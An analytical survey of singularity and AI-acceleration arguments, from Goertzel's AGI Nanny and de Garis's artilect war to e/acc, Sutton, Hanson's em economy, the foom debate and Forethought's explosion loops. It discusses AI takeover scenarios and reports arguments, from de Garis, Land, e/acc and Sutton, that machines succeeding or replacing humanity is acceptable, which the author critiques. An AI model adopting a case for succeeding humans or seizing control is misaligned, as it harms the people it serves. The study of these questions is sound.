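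Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, though he suspected that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He thought human values were robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. But all this variation occurred among creatures with much the same brains, so it is little evidence that human values would survive a move to a machine. The institute's supporters also worried less about values drifting than about how hard it would be to get them into a machine.

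Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected fairly gradual progress up to that point, which would give researchers time to study weaker systems. A very fast rise could still follow, and he said he could not estimate the odds of one. He had no firm view on how such a takeoff would end, and expected experiments to show which features of an AGI mattered.

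More generally, he complained that the institute had shown only that a disaster was possible, not that it was likely. This is a fair criticism of the Scary Idea as he stated it, but a much smaller risk could still be a reason not to build AGI. If the chance of extinction were 5 percent, the Scary Idea would be false, but building AGI would still be reckless unless waiting was about as dangerous. Goertzel thought it was. He doubted that unaided humans could manage nanotechnology and biotechnology, and he joked that people who held back AGI for speculative reasons were killing his grandmother.

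Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rely on current physics, which might be wrong, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might permit a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. The institute later acknowledged that its mathematical research had fallen short, which supports his doubt, but the lack of a proof is as good a reason to wait as to go ahead without one.

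He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and using experiments to develop a theory of their ethics. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. Yet in the same essay he wrote that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress, which, if true, would rule out a pause.

### A nanny for two hundred years

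The following year, Goertzel (2011) took up the last of these options in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He imagined a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block any technology that threatened its goals. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years, a period he admitted was arbitrary, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. People would use the time to work out what kind of singularity they wanted.

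The argument has five premises: halting technology is not feasible; small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources; humans are getting worse at monitoring those groups; a nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that could reliably bring about a good singularity; and a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable.

Critics have mainly disputed the claim that a nanny would be easier to build than Friendly AI. *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry, cites a paper in which Muehlhauser and Salamon suggest that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that Goertzel's nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and proposes a worldwide police system run by narrow AI instead. Goertzel replied that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them, and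 that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology. This answers the fear that the nanny would turn selfish, but not Yudkowsky's older worry that a machine would also protect mistaken goals.

To guard against such mistakes, Goertzel wanted the nanny to be open to suggestions that it had misread its goals, though he granted that it might misread this instruction too. It would also avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, so it would have to work out what people would think if they were better informed. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition requires the same thing on a larger scale, and Goertzel had called that proposal "incredibly infeasible".

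The nanny fits badly with much else he believed. In 2010 he argued that any practical system with high general intelligence would be unpredictable to some degree, yet people would have to rely on the nanny for two centuries. He wanted power over AI spread widely, but the nanny would hold more power than any government in history. He suggested that an open, democratic, international project could build it, which would spread the power over its design but not the power it had once running. The proposal does fit his belief that humans need AGI's help to survive their other inventions.

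Goertzel felt the conflict himself. He called the idea of an AI nanny odious, compared it to government, and said he was asking people to think about one rather than build one. When he imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw after the machine was already in charge, his only answer was "Oops." His 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a nanny that would hold off the singularity forever, which would contradict his own premise that permanent restraint is undesirable.

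### De Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis, a friend of Goertzel's who worked on artificial brains in Japan, Belgium and China, had much less hope for humans. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) predicted that machine intelligence would raise the main political question of the twenty-first century. He calls a godlike machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". His 2005 book *The Artilect War* describes how a dispute over whether to build artilects could lead to the deadliest war in history.

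In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper summarizing his book of the same name, de Garis starts from the physical limits of computing. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could flip it 10¹⁵ times a second, the object would perform about 10³⁹ flips a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶. He recognizes that ordinary computing at this speed would produce too much heat. Erasing 10⁴⁰ bits a second at room temperature would release at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He therefore relies on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. He concedes that fast hardware is not automatically intelligent, and expects brain science to supply what else is needed.

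He expects people to divide into three camps:

- Cosmists want to build artilects. They see it as humanity's destiny and almost as a religion.
- Terrans oppose building them, because an artilect might one day regard humans as pests and exterminate them.
- Cyborgs, or Cyborgists, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

The Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict, but de Garis thinks they will make it worse. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he argues that a grain of sand storing one bit on each atom would compute far more than a brain, so a baby with such a grain in its head would no longer be human. Terrans would therefore see Cyborgs as future artilects.

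In de Garis's scenario, robots get smarter every year, political parties form around the question, and people assassinate executives and sabotage factories. The Terrans know they will lose once artilects exist, so they have to strike first. The Cosmists expect the attack and arm themselves. De Garis estimates the death toll by extending a graph of major wars, from 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. On that trend, a war late in this century would kill billions, which he calls "gigadeath".

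A curve through three chosen wars is poor evidence. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed some 20 million people or more in the 1850s and 1860s, and no war since 1945 has killed as many as the Second World War. De Garis also reports that his lecture audiences split roughly evenly when he asks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. But people who attend lectures on godlike machines are an unusual sample, and few of those who vote no would kill to prevent it. The incentive to strike first is a stronger argument, since countries have started wars for similar reasons. It depends on neither side being able to trust the other to stop building or arming, so an agreement with inspections would weaken it. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, also reported to the Extropians a less violent version in which the Cosmists escape into space and leave the Earth to the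 Terrans.

De Garis is torn, but in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) he says that human extinction would be a lesser tragedy than never creating artilects. He values one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings. This is about how many times faster than a brain he thinks an asteroid-sized artilect could run, but he gives no reason to think that a mind's worth is proportional to its speed. He admits that the ranking sounds monstrous, and says a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work. He warns people because he thinks humanity should have the chance to refuse.

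Goertzel also calls himself a Cosmist, but his version is much milder. He hopes to merge with superintelligent machines, and he wants anyone who would rather stay human to have that choice.

### The will of the universe

De Garis felt guilty about working on artilects, but effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the next movement to favor building quickly, was cheerful about it. It began among anonymous Twitter accounts in 2022. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* describes it as a deliberate parody of effective altruism, a movement that tries to measure how to do the most good and spends heavily on AI safety. In 2023 Forbes revealed that one of e/acc's founders, known as Beff Jezos, was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

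In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Beff Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter receiving a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They infer that the universe favors whatever captures the most free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Life does this by replicating, and intelligence does it by finding new resources. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as the intelligence that allocates them. They conclude that people should speed up this process and follow the "will of the universe".

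The physics does not support so much. One of the theorems behind England's work compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backward:

P(forward)/P(backward) = e^(S/k)

Here S is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forward as backward. The formula explains why some changes are hard to undo, but it doesn't predict which of two possible changes will happen or how quickly. A sheet of paper would produce a lot of entropy by burning, yet it can lie on a desk for decades. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter also suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

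The argument also shifts from a universe that favors turning energy into entropy to civilizations that turn energy into "utility". A forest fire produces entropy much faster than a forest does, but nobody considers it more valuable. Even if the universe did favor something, people would need a further reason to help it. A reader of Beff's post imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

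Beff and bayeslord base their case for markets on Fisher's theorem from biology, which says roughly that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy's firms grow at 2 percent a year and half at 6 percent. The average growth rate initially rises by 0.04 percentage points a year, as the faster firms' share of the economy grows. If the rates are 0 and 8 percent, it rises four times as fast. They conclude that regulation slows progress by making firms more alike. This is a reasonable argument for letting people experiment, but selection works because bad variants fail and the rest survive, so it gives no protection against an experiment that destroys the whole population.

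### Three reasons to hurry

People who want to build AGI quickly often give safety and wealth as their reasons, and some add that the machines matter more than we do. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one without the others.

Goertzel makes the best case that building AGI sooner is safer. He argues that other dangerous technologies are coming anyway, that AGI could help protect us from them, and that researchers will only learn how AGIs behave by building some. But this argument depends more on the order of events than on their speed. AGI has to arrive before an engineered plague, and researchers have to learn how to control AGI before a superintelligence arrives. Hurrying makes it more likely that AGI arrives before the plague, but it leaves researchers less time to learn how to control it.

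Spreading power widely does not require speed either. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. Goertzel also wants power spread widely, but without the delay. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he rejects both the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone and a September call for the leading AI companies to slow down.

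The claim that building AGI faster makes a country richer rests on simple arithmetic. If AI raised economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, a country that started a year late would be about 7 percent poorer at every later date than if it had started on time. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, adds that delay causes deaths that technology would have prevented. But average income can rise while many people become worse off. Goertzel, in *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems*, warns that the transition could be brutal even if it leads to abundance. Wealth also doesn't guarantee safety. De Garis expects machine intelligence to make the whole planet wealthy for decades before the war he predicts.

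The gains may also come more slowly than accelerationists hope. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (Geohot, 2026), the engineer George Hotz points out that a chip takes three months to make and a boat from China takes three weeks, regardless of how intelligent the people waiting for them are. Hotz no longer believes in a hard takeoff, but he still thinks machines or human-machine hybrids will probably succeed humanity in the long run. He doesn't see this forecast as a reason to hurry.

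By 2026 the argument about wealth and safety had moved into American elections. Xataka reports that a political committee funded by Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had raised more than $75 million to oppose AI regulation, while Anthropic had given $20 million to the other side. Much of this money comes from people who stand to profit from AI, which is a reason to check their arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong.

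### Accepting successors

Accelerationists have said openly that machines might matter more than people. The founding notes of e/acc claim no particular loyalty to biological life and compare a preference for human minds to the belief that the sun goes around the Earth. They say a future of intelligent machines without consciousness is no reason for fear, because conscious minds would outcompete such "zombies". This assumes that consciousness gives a mind some advantage, which nobody has shown. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* denies that any of this means accepting murderous AI, and thinks the two sides mainly disagree about whether markets will keep AI aligned with what people value.

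The English philosopher Nick Land, whom the e/acc notes credit with the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence, went further in the 1990s. He saw capitalism as a process that uses humans to create superintelligence and then no longer needs them. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) quotes his prediction that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and accuses his admirers of devaluing human life. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) reports the philosopher Vincent Lê's view that Land's ideas differ radically from most of what is now called accelerationism.

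Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, makes a calmer case. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons why succession is inevitable:

- No government or organization can make humanity act as one.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

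Patel accepts all four, but the last is less certain than Sutton suggests. The most intelligent people rarely run countries, and the owners of machines might keep control of them for a long time. Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it first sounds, because he counts enhanced humans among the possible successors. If people became superintelligent, as Kurzweil hopes, Sutton's forecast would come true without anyone being replaced.

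Sutton also argues for welcoming the change by dividing the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now creates designed minds. He argues that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designers who understand a mind can improve it. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. However, engineers understand the inner workings of today's neural networks much less well than this argument suggests. Patel adds that kinship does not guarantee good behavior, since the Nazis were human too, and nobody should hand power to a future generation of them.

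Sutton answers that most people have never had much influence over the world, and that no species is entitled to decide the whole future. In *The future of AI*, a talk in February, Sutton (2026) urges people to meet AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and to prefer decentralized cooperation to central control based on fear. He isn't in a particular hurry, and NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and considers them an "unalloyed good". According to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it is unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and suggests that some may be more like citizens than tools.

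The most persuasive part of this view is that a mind's value should not depend on what it is made of. If a machine can enjoy its life and understand the universe better than we can, never creating it would be a loss. But that is not a reason to let humans die, any more than having children is a reason to kill their grandparents. Goertzel hopes for a future that contains both humans and such machines. De Garis can justify human extinction only by assuming that nobody can have artilects without risking humanity, and that each artilect has enormous value. A superintelligence might also enjoy nothing at all, in which case accepting its succession would sacrifice people for no benefit.

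Patel wants people to give AIs good values before giving them power, much as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, but he agrees that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession will happen because nobody can organize humanity to prevent it. If people cannot refuse to be succeeded, the change is not voluntary, even if they choose to be proud of their successors.

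## Growth spread across society, from the global brain to Hanson's economics

Some writers expect a singularity without a single mind that leaves humanity behind, such as Good's ultraintelligent machine or de Garis's artilect. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist (not the Turchin who proposed a police system run by narrow AI), and Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, held that people and computers would combine into a system more intelligent than any of its parts. The economist Robin Hanson expects machines to join the economy as workers and make it grow at least a hundred times faster. In Sandberg's terms, these are dispersed takeoffs, whereas Yudkowsky expects a local one inside a single project.

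### Metasystem transitions and the global brain

Turchin called the joining of parts into a larger whole a metasystem transition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which he wrote with Cliff Joslyn, describes several copies of a system S, perhaps with variations, uniting in a new system, S′. If S′ also contains a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and how many there are, then S′ is a metasystem, and its creation is a metasystem transition.

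The classic example is the evolution of animals from single cells. A free-living cell feeds and divides on its own. Some cells began to stay together, at first controlled only by whatever held them in place. Their descendants specialized into tissues and organs, and hormones and nerves came to regulate the whole body. Turchin (1991) adds that the controlling part often consists of modified copies of the original system, such as nerve cells, which are specialized cells, or army officers, who are soldiers with special training.

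Each transition also creates a new highest activity, which is control of the previous one. In Turchin and Joslyn's sequence, control of movement gives simple reflexes, and several steps later control of thinking gives culture. A global brain would be a further step. The sequence doesn't include a rate of change, so unlike Kurzweil's curves, it can't be used to predict when that step should come.

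Heylighen defines the global brain as the "distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents" that interact through the internet. He compares it to the nervous system of a single organism whose cells are people. A serious weakness of this comparison is that people have their own children and interests, and often do better at one another's expense. Cells in a body have little to gain by competing, because nearly all of them carry the same genes and can pass them on only through the body's eggs or sperm.

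The internet also doesn't meet Turchin's definition very well. It connects people but doesn't control what they do or how many of them there are. Markets and governments exert some control, but none of them governs the whole world. People might not welcome a stronger mechanism if it controlled them the way a body controls its cells, which divide and die as the body requires.

### Why a brain in a vat might not explode

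Heylighen uses the global brain to answer Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he argues that intelligence depends on rich, constant interaction with the outside world through senses and actions. A closed system that only redesigns itself lacks that interaction, so he concludes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a network of humans, computers and other technologies.

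One exception is an environment that a machine can fully simulate. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Those rules describe everything a player needs to deal with. No such rules exist for curing diseases or running a company, so a machine has to try things and see what happens, and Heylighen's argument is much stronger there.

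Even so, Heylighen shows at most that a superintelligence would need a great deal of contact with the world, not that it would be spread across the world as a global brain. A company can connect its machine to laboratories, robots and millions of customers and still keep control of it.

The idea has new supporters now that AI systems work in groups. In *The God Test*, which Undark (2026) reviewed, Robert Wright expects something like a global brain whose neurons are increasingly AIs. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a more detailed case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization rather than better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system as a whole was more capable than he was.

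For evidence from AI, Evans and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They report that two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce internal debates in which different perspectives question and check one another, although nobody trained them specifically to debate. Strengthening this behavior made the models more accurate. Evans and colleagues conclude that intelligence will grow "like a city". They want people to design institutions for AI agents in which, for example, a labor department's AI audits a company's hiring software.

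These experiments suggest that good reasoning resembles a conversation, but the conversation takes place inside one model, on one owner's computers. If a company ran a million copies that argued among themselves, outsiders would still face a single very capable organization. Evans and colleagues complain that fear of a single great mind encourages policies against a technology that may never exist, but this is less reassuring if one owner could control a whole society of agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more cautious and lists large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and recursive improvement.

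### Hanson's three growth modes

Hanson bases his case for a dispersed takeoff on economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output since two million BC as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In a May 2000 revision, he fitted the model to 54 estimates and compared the results with the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared.

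| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

To join two eras, he combined their outputs, x and y, in a formula that economists use for things that can partly replace each other:

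C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the outputs simply add up. The higher a is, the more sudden the switch to the faster mode. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor. For industry it gave a = 0.094, a very gradual switch, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other.

A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. The economy will double every 1.3 weeks if the next mode speeds up growth by the same factor as farming did (329 divided by 246), or every 2.3 weeks if it does so by the same factor as industry did (329 divided by 144). At the slower rate, output would grow about seven million-fold in a year.

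Three doubling times give only two speed-ups to generalize from. Even if we generously assume that all speed-ups, past and future, come from the same statistical distribution, the next one has only a one in three chance of falling between those two, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Adding the speed-up from brain growth raises the chance of staying within the observed range to one in two, but brain size isn't economic output. These odds apply only if there is another growth mode.

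Hanson's other model, which adds four exponential curves, fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7. It splits the industrial era into one mode that doubles every 58 years and another that doubles every 15. In this model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. An economy that doubled every four years would be extraordinary, but governments and workers would have much longer to adjust to it than to one that doubled every few weeks.

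The ancient data are also thin. Hanson used just two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. The economist Bradford DeLong, who built the series, explains in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014) that he combined population figures with largely Malthusian estimates of income, which assume that extra output mostly fed extra people. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modeled the same history, doubted that fancy mathematics on such bad data gives more insight than a verbal argument.

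Recent growth has also been slower than Hanson's preferred model implies. In that model, the industrial mode's contribution overtook the older mode's in 2020, when the growth rate should have been halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in 12 or 13 years. In the 2010s, the world economy grew by 3 to 4 percent a year, which doubles output in about 20 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century fell well behind the long-term trend.

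The model is even less reliable about dates. If each mode lasts for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming mode did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072. Hanson became more cautious about the forecast. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but in the version quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* it "could see" one. In the December 2000 abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

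### An economy of copied minds

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson looks for an innovation that would affect nearly everything, because the pattern in past growth rates doesn't explain what would cause the next jump. He rules out radical nanotechnology because it would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10 percent of the American economy. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he concludes that the trigger must be something that can replace human labor.

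Hanson thought the best chance of this within a century was whole brain emulation. Technicians would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, then run a model of it on a computer. If the scan and the models of neurons were accurate, the emulation, or "em", would respond as the original person would. Nobody would need to understand how the mind worked. The first em might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less.

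Economists have a standard reason to think such copies would change the growth rate. When labor earns two-thirds of income, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only about 26 percent (2^(1/3) = 1.26), and further machines add less and less. If factories can also make workers, both can double together and output doubles too. Growth then depends on how long factories take to produce their own value in new machines and workers. If they need a month, the economy can double in a month. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) makes this argument and adds that ems could grow enormously before they ran short of raw materials or land.

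In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson predicts a doubling time of between a week and a month, but his figures there imply three weeks to three months. He starts from an economy that doubles every 15 years and speeds it up by 60 to 250 times. Starting from the 6.3 years in the earlier paper gives roughly the range he published.

Hanson's forecast also doesn't require machines to become smarter than people, so it is easier to apply to the AI systems that companies have built instead of ems. Any machine that did most jobs as well as a human, and that factories could copy cheaply, would have much the same effect on growth.

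Hanson's relatively calm view of machine motives is harder to apply to language models. Ems would be copies of human minds, with human feelings and habits, and he expects them to gossip, fall in love and commit crimes as people do. He doubts that they would exterminate us, since groups that trade, befriend and marry one another rarely go to war. He compares this to short people not plotting to murder tall ones, but ems would think thousands of times faster than humans, and no such gap separates short people from tall ones. His argument also relies on ems being copies of human brains, which language models are not.

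Few humans could live on their wages in this economy, because employers would pay no more for a human than for an equally good machine. Most ems would be poor too, because investors would copy the most productive workers until wages barely covered a small body, some power and a network connection. Hanson thinks that if docile minds worked best, there might be trillions of copies of a few very docile people.

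Owners of land and businesses that make machines would grow richer about as fast as the economy grows. A thousand dollars that kept pace through ten doublings would become about a million. IEET's *Next Big Thing* reports Hanson's warning that people with no income except from their labor could die. This is a reason to own assets before the transition starts. Hanson has also proposed insurance that pays out if machines take most jobs, which would help people who have too little to invest. The insurer would have to hold assets that rise in value when this happens, or it would go bankrupt when people needed it.

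These assets are worthless to humans if the machines or their owners can take them away. Hanson has therefore argued that keeping law and property rights working matters more than whether machines share our values. He hopes that machines will rely on the same laws to keep peace among themselves, so that robbing humans would threaten their own property. There is some historical support for this, but European settlers in North America respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people already living there.

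### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson's advice assumes that no single project will take over the world before the rest of the economy catches up. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden local takeoff. In a passage reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky says he means a takeoff that lasts "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and ends with an AI far smarter than anything else around.

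Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools that improve one another, develops them in secret, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He said the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without taking over any industry.

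Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought that even visiting the future to see a modern computer would not have helped Engelbart much. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, because better tools still left the designers with the same brains.

They also disagreed about whether a project could keep its gains. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead grows when success depends on a few crucial choices or early wins make later ones easier, and it shrinks when information leaks or rivals use the same standards or buy parts from one another. He thought early life had eliminated all its rivals, while farming and industry had spread more evenly because people could copy them. Yudkowsky accepted every factor but added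 the speed at which a competitor can turn its output back into a resource, which he expected to outweigh the leaks.

The rise of humans over apes was his best historical example. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have built cities and spacecraft, and chimpanzees got no share of the gains. Hanson credited accumulated culture more. His figures support him on the speed of growth, since better brains did not produce rapid growth until people had farms and factories. For most of two million years, the human population doubled only about once every 250,000 years.

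Yudkowsky has the stronger case on who benefited, because chimpanzees could not copy human brains and so never caught up. But a company can hire a rival's engineers, read its papers or steal its software, so the example supports a local takeoff only if AI improvements are hard to copy or arrive too quickly for rivals to copy in time.

### Who has done better so far

The evidence so far favors Hanson's view that advances in AI leak between competitors. Several companies have produced language models of similar ability within months of one another, often using methods that a competitor had published, and some give their models away. Progress has also required enormous spending on chips and data centers. Yudkowsky once expected his own small institute to build the decisive AI, but nothing so far suggests that a group that size could have done it.

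The evidence is mixed on whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Most large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and much of the improvement since then has come from making these networks larger. Progress therefore seems to depend more on a few large insights than Hanson suggested. But companies have also made many small improvements to data, chips and training methods.

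Hanson was wrong about the likely route. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but language models already do some of the work he expected ems to do. He also praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing commonsense facts into a database. Language models learned far more by training on text people had written for other purposes.

An analysis quoted by Longterm Wiki concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better" on specific predictions. A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suspected that the post interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted, and Yudkowsky thinks he came off better. The verdict for Hanson seems right for events since 2008. But Yudkowsky's main claim is about what happens once AI can improve itself without much human help, and people still direct most AI research. The lack of a sudden takeoff so far is only weak evidence about what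 will happen then.

### Three loops with different owners

Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be partly right, because AI can speed up its own development in more than one way. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. It measures progress in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

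| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance the loop alone accelerates progress | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design of chips and the machines that make them | Many months to update factories and make new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

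A loop accelerates progress if doubling the work that goes in more than doubles what comes out. For software, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This range includes both accelerating and slowing progress, so the evidence supports odds of acceleration of about 50 percent at most. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is essentially Hanson's argument about ems. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials get scarce faster than technology can compensate.

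Forethought expects the loops to start in the order shown in the table and to add to one another. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent with software and chip technology combined, and 90 percent with all three. It calls these figures very rough and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and war. On these estimates, even if the software loop failed, a slower intelligence explosion could follow after AI had spread through factories and mines.

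In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows, and the industrial feedback loops drive growth later. Observers would first see something like Yudkowsky's local takeoff and then something like Hanson's economy-wide growth. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

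Each type of explosion would give power to different companies and countries. A software explosion needs only the chips that already exist, so it would most likely happen in the United States, and one company could end up with most of the power. If the explosion also included chip technology, that company would depend on suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could slow it down or bargain with it. An explosion that included chip production would also need energy, mines and construction workers or robots, so countries that can build quickly would gain influence. Forethought names China and Saudi Arabia, and suggests authoritarian governments may have an advantage because they can remove obstacles to construction.

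This complicates the hope that a dispersed takeoff would be fairer. Power could spread across many countries and still belong to a few people in each. Hanson's advice to own assets would help investors, but workers with no savings would depend on insurance or on a government willing to share the gains.

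## What each school would count as the singularity having begun

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said the singularity was close or had already begun. After Google's developer conference on May 20, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam writes in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis regarded the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. In July Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both said we were already in the singularity.

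Musk's post is dated July 22, and Altman's podcast interview came out three days later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Other reports differ on the sequence. Shivam writes that Musk endorsed Altman's framing, while The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* puts Musk's post a few weeks before Altman's remark. The confusion may arise because Musk had made similar declarations before. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* dates one to January, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mentions others from 2025 and 2017 in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

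### What Altman meant, and how others answered

Altman had already made this claim in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". But he saw only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code". The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he said in the July interview that no single moment marked the tipping point. So Altman seems to mean that we are early in a long process.

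Altman doesn't use "event horizon" in Vinge's sense either. Vinge meant a point beyond which the future can't be foreseen, but Altman predicts in the same essay that AI systems will produce novel scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical work will be commonplace by 2027. He probably means a point of no return. Bostrom used the same image when Business Insider asked him about the claim. He said a person falling into a black hole can "glide over the hole's event horizon" while everything still seems the same. If the singularity is like that, people living through it can't tell whether it has begun.

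In terms that are easier to check, Bostrom also said he saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he did not believe the threshold had been met and did not think Altman believed it either. He pointed out that a month earlier Altman had expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The two men seem to use "singularity" differently. Altman's statements are consistent if he thinks the singularity begins years before machines do most of the research.

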